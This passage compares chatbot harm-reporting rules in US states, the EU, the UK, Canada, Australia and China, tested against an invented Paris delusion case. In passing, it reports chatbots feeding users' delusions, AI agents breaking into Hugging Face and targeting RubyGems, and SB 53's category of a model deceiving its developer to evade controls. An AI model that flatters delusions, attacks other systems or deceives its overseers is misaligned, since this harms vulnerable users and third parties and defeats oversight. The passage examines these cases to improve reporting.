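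These additions would fix some of the problems with California's count. Colorado could tell whether 30,000 notices came from a small app with many users in trouble or a huge one with few, which California's Office of Suicide Prevention can't do. Colorado could also see that 40% of Company A's notices in the example above went to people who didn't need them.

But if companies report only precision, one that misses most true cases can look better than one that catches them. Company B would report that 92% of its notices were correct, compared with 60% for Company A, even though B missed seven times as many conversations about suicide.

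The draft rules come close to requiring operators to report recall, the share of true cases that they found, but don't require it. Operators would have to explain how they identify and measure failures, including cases they should have detected but didn't, and give the values of whatever performance measures they use. A company that has never looked for missed cases could comply by describing some other measure. The final rules should require every operator to have people review a random sample of conversations without notices, and to publish the estimated recall with its margin of error.

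The draft defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for sensitivity and specificity, among other things. Its examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the suicide question in a common depression questionnaire. Both depend on asking a person set questions, which a classifier reading a chat doesn't do. A company could use such a scale to guide the people who check its notices, but that wouldn't validate the classifier.

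Operators would also have to describe their protocols in enough detail for officials to evaluate them. The draft suggests that they cover when a person reviews a case, what threshold triggers the review, when the operator contacts the police, and how it handles risks that build up over repeated conversations. It also suggests that they list any situation in which the operator detects a risk but neither shows a crisis resource nor involves a person, and explain why. Officials could ask for the underlying records or a demonstration, and the operator would have 30 days to provide them. The other four states have no comparable check on their reports.

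For children, the draft would require operators to report how they handled complaints from outside the company, which the suicide figures leave out. An operator would have to count how many people told it that a minor had seen sexual content or had a sexual interaction with the chatbot. It would then report how many of these complaints it had confirmed, rejected, or not yet resolved, and the average and median time to resolve them. It would separately count the cases it found itself. The same figures would work just as well for reports of suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions, and the attorney general could require them without a new law if he could show that they help measure how well the safeguards work.

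The draft rules contain at least one mistake that needs correcting before they are final. They make the first report due by 1 July 2027 but require it to cover all of 2027.

### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Officials have also asked companies for information without waiting for new laws. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the 16 requests the attorneys general made.

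Several of these requests go well beyond the state laws. The attorneys general asked companies to publicly log incidents and how they corrected them, and to publish a timeline for responding, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. They asked companies that find such outputs to publish the specific changes they make to their training data and tests. The attorneys general also want companies to sort complaints about sycophancy into categories and publish summary statistics, let people complain anonymously, and publish a protocol for when they will contact mental health professionals, the police or parents.

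The letter also asked companies to tell users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. This would be fairly simple after a fault like the GPT-4o update, because a company could send the same short message to everyone who had used that version. It is much harder when one person has spent three months developing a delusion, because the company has to find the conversations and its classifier will sometimes be wrong. Telling a user bluntly that the chatbot misled him might help if he already has doubts, but a user who believes he has made a discovery might take the message as proof that the company is suppressing it. Clinicians should help write these notices, and companies should test how people react before sending them widely.

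The requests aren't legally binding, but attorneys general can investigate companies under existing consumer protection laws, and several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June 2026. The letter is also useful to a company that wants to do more than the minimum, because it covers delusions, which the states' annual figures leave out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has stronger powers to demand information. In 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor possible harm to children and teenagers, according to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546 A -A3 Staff Measure Summary*. In 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. Such demands can produce internal records that no annual report would contain. But they cover only the companies and dates the FTC chooses, and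 the public learns little unless the agency publishes its findings or brings a case.

Neither the orders nor the subpoenas create a lasting duty to report. Padilla, who co-authored Adam's Law with two others, said California was filling a "regulatory void" left by the federal government.

### Objections from industry

Trade groups opposed both California bills, mainly over cost, overlap, age checks and scope. They won several changes to Adam's Law, so some of their objections apply only to earlier drafts.

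TechNet and its allies argued in 2025 that annual reports and audits would be expensive for general chatbots and do little to protect users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help, so they probably already count how often this happens. It argued that companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework", though it conceded that audits could add costs.

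The committee is surely right about the count, since a company that can show a notice can also count how many it has shown. Audits and risk assessments are a bigger burden, particularly for a company with ten employees. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called their cost disproportionate. Adam's Law now lets an operator use one assessment or audit for a group of comparable chatbots, and it also exempts smaller companies from audits until 2032. The exemption covers even a small company whose only product is a romantic companion for teenagers, so it would have been better to base it on both revenue and risk.

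TechNet's objection about overlap was stronger. It pointed out in 2026 that reporting under SB 243 hadn't started, so legislators would be passing a second law without evidence of whether the first was working. It also complained that the two laws would require different reminders for children, separate crisis protocols and different tests for sexual content, and would allow several kinds of lawsuit over a single conversation.

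Adam's Law addressed part of this by deleting SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The two crisis protocols remain, but an operator could write one protocol for all users and add the extra steps for children. Adam's Law also accepts risk assessments and audits done for other laws if they are similar enough. Colorado's draft would do the same for annual reports, so a company could send its California report and add Colorado's extra figures in an appendix. Waiting for a count of notices wouldn't have shown whether SB 243 was working.

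A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that making internal risk analyses public would discourage staff from being candid and invite lawsuits. The final law largely addresses these concerns by letting operators keep their assessments private and keeping the full audits confidential. As a result, parents can't read the test results for a chatbot their child uses. Publishing the results in a standard form while keeping internal discussions private would have been a fairer compromise.

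Age checks raise a more difficult privacy problem. An operator has to know which users are children to treat them differently, and the trade groups warned in 2025 that verifying everyone's age would be intrusive and costly. Adam's Law relies mainly on a signal from the user's device or app store. A parent enters the child's age when setting up the device, and apps then receive only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, without a name or date of birth. An operator can also avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children, though adults might object to a default limit of two hours a day.

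Colorado's draft would forbid operators from making a government ID the only way to prove age, or from using data collected for an age check for anything else. It would also require them to reassess a user's age in light of new evidence, including what the user writes. For example, a user who keeps mentioning homework and her maths teacher may well be 14. Looking for such clues means scanning adults' conversations too, and operators will presumably misclassify some teachers as children.

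Keeping a child's conversations about self-harm for three years is another intrusion, and a leak could hurt a teenager who has since recovered. The duty covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, and only after the operator has notified a parent of a threat or learned of serious harm. This limit seems reasonable, but operators should store these records separately and let very few staff read them.

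Advocates disagreed about whether a children's safety bill should also cover adults. CalChamber (2026), in an April letter for an industry coalition, objected that the bill referred in places to "users" of any age. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked legislators to cover everyone. The final version mostly says "child user."

The change gives companies clearer rules, but it leaves out most of the people known to have developed delusions with chatbots. The median age in the Human Line Project's 185 accounts was 35. If a 35-year-old Californian dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, Adam's Law doesn't require the operator to tell his family or keep the chats. Under SB 243, the state's figures will include him only if the chatbot showed him a helpline number.

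## What general AI laws and other countries require

Most general AI laws deal with catastrophes, or with AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. A psychiatric breakdown after months of chatbot use fits neither description. The European Union comes closest to requiring a report, through its rules for the most capable AI models, but a company could still argue that they don't require one.

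An invented case makes the laws easier to compare. A 41-year-old man in Paris talks to ChatGPT every night for five months and comes to believe he has found a secret code in the Métro map. He stops sleeping, loses his job and ends up in hospital with delusions. His sister writes to OpenAI.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text.

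Serious harm to one person's health is enough to count as a serious incident under the Act. The Act doesn't mention mental illness. But under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm includes a condition that requires a hospital stay and a psychological disease that keeps someone from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. The man in Paris would meet both tests.

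It is less clear whether his conversations were an "incident or malfunction". The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and gives misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may be doing what its training rewarded, so its maker could argue that there was no unplanned deviation. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, because in its October 2025 tests it treated bad replies to users with signs of psychosis as failures to fix.

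### High-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died. The duty covers systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or sorting emergency calls, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't on the list.

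A few chatbots might qualify as high-risk. The list includes systems intended to recognise emotions from biometric data, so a voice companion designed to detect sadness in a user's voice could be high-risk, while one that infers it from text would not. A therapy chatbot may count as a medical device. If it does, the AI Act limits the Article 73 report to breaches of fundamental rights, and reports of harm to health fall under the EU's separate rules on medical devices.

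The EU has also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments didn't postpone Article 73, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

The same amendments changed who receives some reports. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises advanced AI, is now solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If such a system were high-risk, the company would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. For an American company with its EU base in Dublin, that would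 be Ireland, even if the patient were in Paris.

### The most capable models

Article 55 contains the duty most likely to cover the Paris case. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

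This duty began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break it. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were already on the market when the duty began, providers have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers GPT-4o, which came out in 2024 and produced most of the chats in the 19 logs of delusional spirals.

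The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines. The Code is a voluntary document that companies can use to show they are complying with the Act. Google and OpenAI agreed to it and Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company that doesn't sign still has the duty and must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

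| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |

Unlike the Act, the Code specifies that harm to health may be "mental and/or physical". The initial report must cover, as far as the company knows, the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model, the material showing the model's involvement, and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then, it must have analysed the root cause, including the relevant outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.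 For a delusion, this would mean reviewing months of conversation.

The Code also requires companies to look for incidents outside their own logs, in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities. Samwald and colleagues explain that evidence may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to keep track of relevant information beforehand. The Code requires companies to keep their documentation for at least five years.

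On a plain reading, a company that has signed the Code should report the hospital admission if it finds that its model probably contributed. But companies must also interpret every commitment in light of the Code's main purpose, which is to manage *systemic* risks, meaning those with large effects across the EU market or on society. Every company must assess four of these: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means distorting the beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, not those of one ordinary user. Public mental health appears only among the examples that companies consider when they look for further risks.

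A company's lawyers could therefore argue that the Code doesn't cover one user's breakdown. But the Code is better read as covering it, because the deadlines refer to the death of "a person" and harm to "a person's health", with no minimum number. One breakdown may also be the first sign of a fault that affects thousands of users. Still, the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

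The European Commission published a form for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Chatbot companies in Europe therefore already have a statement much like the one that protects American drug companies, though it may not reassure a company facing families' lawsuits in California.

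So far, public arguments about this duty have concerned AI agents that attacked or misused other computer systems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026), OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face but filed no formal report when it later discovered that its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems. OpenAI said it could not confirm claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

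If companies and regulators disagree about whether a hacking incident qualifies, they will probably disagree more about a delusion, whose cause is harder to establish. The public may not find out, because the Act makes the information companies submit confidential. A family couldn't easily learn whether OpenAI had reported their case, or whether it had ever reported a suicide.

### How the causal link limits reporting

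All these EU duties depend on a link between the AI and the harm. Under Article 73, a company must report as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, it must report even if it only suspects a link. The Code similarly covers links that a company establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood".

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is stricter about causation. It treats an incident as the cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or would more likely than not have been avoided. Indirect causes count too. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the maker must report the resulting harm. The same could apply if a chatbot feeds a man's delusion, and the delusion leads him to stop sleeping and then to become dangerously ill.

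This guidance doesn't apply to Article 55, but a company might borrow its test. Suppose that 100 people are hospitalized with delusions after heavy chatbot use, and that 30 of them would not have been hospitalized without the chatbot, but nobody can tell which 30. Each case then has a 30% chance of having been caused by the chatbot. A company that reports only cases its chatbot *probably* caused would report none of them, although the chatbot had caused 30. A drug company would have to report all 100 as suspected reactions if families or doctors had sent in valid reports, and regulators could then notice the pattern.

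The draft guidance also excludes harm that results from users' "wrong, unexpected use" of a system. OpenAI has made a related argument in court about Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT. But the guidance covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users are in distress, so it could hardly call it unexpected when one of them confides in the chatbot.

The company also judges the cause before any regulator has seen the case. If it never looks for the conversation, it may never establish a likely link between the model and the harm. The AI Office could fix this for general-purpose models by stating that a credible allegation from a relative, doctor or coroner is enough to require an initial report, and that the company can give its opinion on the cause later. The Office would receive more reports of harm the model didn't cause, but the Code already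 lets companies put similar incidents in one report, which would keep the paperwork manageable.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that the AI commits autonomously, or loss of control.

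Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Could one user's death or breakdown count? |
|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because the harm is far below the threshold |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Only if someone had broken into or stolen the model |
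| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | A single death is enough, but someone would have to show loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | No, because it concerns the model's conduct towards its developer |

A suicide could realistically qualify only under the third kind. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot that acted against its safety training was out of its developer's control. But most people would take the phrase to mean that a system's operators can't direct it or shut it down, and OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any time. A delusion without physical injury wouldn't qualify even under the lawyer's reading.

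The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some harms because of their cause, not just because too few people died. If a bad update contributed to 60 suicides in a month, they probably wouldn't count, because the deaths wouldn't come from a weapon, a listed crime that a model committed autonomously, or a model that had escaped control.

When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days after discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the legal research site Counsel Stack, the report covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

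The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the office to send the legislature a report on these incidents every year from January 2027. The companies' own reports might not be public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. That deadline is shorter than California's, but the law is no broader. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the act's definitions largely into line with California's. A New Yorker's suicide after chatbot use would fall outside the act for the same reasons.

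These limits make sense for laws about catastrophes. A state emergency office that coordinates responses to earthquakes and wildfires is poorly suited to receive psychiatric case histories. But politicians and companies sometimes say the two laws require AI companies to report safety incidents, and readers could easily assume that a death would count as one.

### What California's experts recommended

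*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned from a group of academics and policy experts, argued in June 2025 that even well-designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to learn about harms after AI systems are released. It favoured a system in which developers must report harms and users can choose to. Agencies that already regulate the affected area could then act on the reports, which might avoid the need for new powers.

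SB 53 adopted the structure of that proposal. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a single mechanism for reports from both developers and the public. But the legislature restricted it to critical safety incidents, which excludes most of the harms that adverse event reporting is good at finding. A woman whose brother had become deluded could fill in the form, but the office would have no reason to treat his illness as a critical safety incident.

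California's companion chatbot laws don't fill this gap for adults, so the experts' recommendation on adverse events among ordinary users has mostly not become law.

The main federal bills of late 2026 would probably not change this. In December, the AI policy publication Transformer described them as proposals to evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had passed by then.

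### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canada had no general AI law at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A bill to create one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. After the shooting, federal ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard on when AI companies must report threats. OpenAI promised more flexible criteria for referrals and a direct point of contact for Canadian police.

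Canada's privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company normally has to tell the person whose information it disclosed afterwards. OpenAI was therefore probably free to call the police if it judged the danger to be an emergency, but this law did not require it to.

A duty to report threats would address the Tumbler Ridge families' complaint, but it would not help someone like the man in Paris, who threatened nobody. The duty would also have to cover threats that are not "imminent", or a company could legally make the same decision again. Canada could use the same legislation to require reports of deaths and psychiatric admissions, but these should go to a health or product safety agency. The police have no use for a report that someone is already in hospital, and sending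 them such reports would discourage families from writing in.

### Britain, Australia and China

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search services and to services where users share content with one another. It covers only some chatbots, and in February 2026 the government said it would close that gap for illegal content. The Act is mainly about assessing risks and dealing with harmful material, and it doesn't require a company to report a user's death.

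The UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information from a company to help a coroner investigate a child's death. This power did not produce records from Google in Leo Barber's case, and it does not apply when an adult dies.

Britain's medical device rules are stricter. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report a serious incident to the medicines regulator within 15 days, or within 10 if it involved a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health. As in the United States, the rules cover a chatbot only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

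Australia's online safety regulator can make companies answer questions about their safeguards, as it did with four companion chatbot services, but it chooses when to ask. Australian consumer law also requires a supplier of consumer goods to notify the government within two days of learning of a death, serious injury or serious illness that its product may have caused. The supplier must do this even if it disagrees about the cause, as long as it knows that somebody else thinks the product may have been responsible, so a letter from a relative could start the two-day period.

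Australia's reporting rule is close to what is needed for chatbots, but it was written for products such as toys and heaters. Its definition of serious injury or illness covers only acute physical conditions, which excludes delusions. A suicide could qualify as a death. The law counts computer software as goods, but a company could argue that a chatbot running on its own servers is a service. If Australia made clear that the law covers such chatbots and added psychiatric admissions, it would have a working duty to report without a new AI law.

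China's internet regulator proposed another approach in December 2025, in draft rules for AI that imitates human personality. If a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would thus require companies to act on signs of danger rather than report outcomes. This might save lives, but companies would need enough staff to join conversations at any hour, and would have to hold emergency contact details for users who may not want their families to know.

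### The case in Paris

Suppose the sister's letter reaches OpenAI on 1 March 2027. She names ChatGPT, gives the date of her brother's admission and describes his belief about the Métro map. She doesn't know which email address he used for his account.

OpenAI has agreed to the Code, so its deadline depends on when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. Counting from the letter, the initial report is due by 16 March. OpenAI might claim that it becomes aware only once staff have found the conversations, but then a company could extend the deadline by searching slowly. The Code allows for gaps, so OpenAI could report what the sister wrote and state that it was still looking for the account.

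The staff's findings may decide whether OpenAI has to report at all. If they find in the logs that ChatGPT confirmed the code night after night and advised him to ignore his sister, a causal link is reasonably likely. If he had two earlier psychotic episodes and ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to see a doctor, OpenAI could fairly conclude that a causal link is not reasonably likely. If he has deleted the chats, OpenAI may be unable to judge, and the Code doesn't make clear what a company should do then. OpenAI should still report, because missing evidence is no reason to think the chatbot was harmless.

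If OpenAI sends the initial report on the last day, the first update is due by 13 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 June, the final report is due by 29 August. If the man dies in the meantime, the 10-day deadline applies to his death. OpenAI can leave out his name, and EU privacy law may require it to.

The table shows how other rules would treat the same facts, moving the man to another country where necessary.

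| Rule | Would the company have to report his admission? | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because a general chatbot isn't high-risk | No report |
| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Probably, if a causal link is reasonably likely | AI Office, within 15 days |
| EU medical device rules | Only if the maker intends the chatbot for a medical purpose | French medicines agency, within 10 days for an unexpected serious deterioration |
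| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No report |
| Canadian privacy law | No, though it allows disclosure in an emergency | No report |
| British medical device rules | Only if the maker intends the chatbot for a medical purpose | Medicines regulator, within 10 days for an unexpected serious deterioration |
| Australian consumer law | No, because delusions aren't a physical illness, though a suicide might count | For a death, the government, within 2 days |

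The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, might also apply. It requires manufacturers to notify national authorities without undue delay when a consumer product kills someone or seriously harms their health. It isn't settled whether a chatbot on a company's servers is a "product" under this law, and the manufacturer would again have to accept that the product was the cause. The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess risks to users' well-being, but not to report what happened to this man.

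The outcome would also change if he had used a small companion app built on another company's model. The app's maker would receive the sister's letter, but the duty under Article 55 falls only on the model's developer. The developer might never hear about the case unless its contract required the app's maker to pass on serious complaints.

The AI Act lets people complain directly to the authorities, so the sister doesn't have to rely on OpenAI. The AI Office can use its powers over systems such as ChatGPT once it receives a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. In the same letter, she should ask OpenAI to preserve her brother's conversations, because an authority that takes up the case months later will need them.
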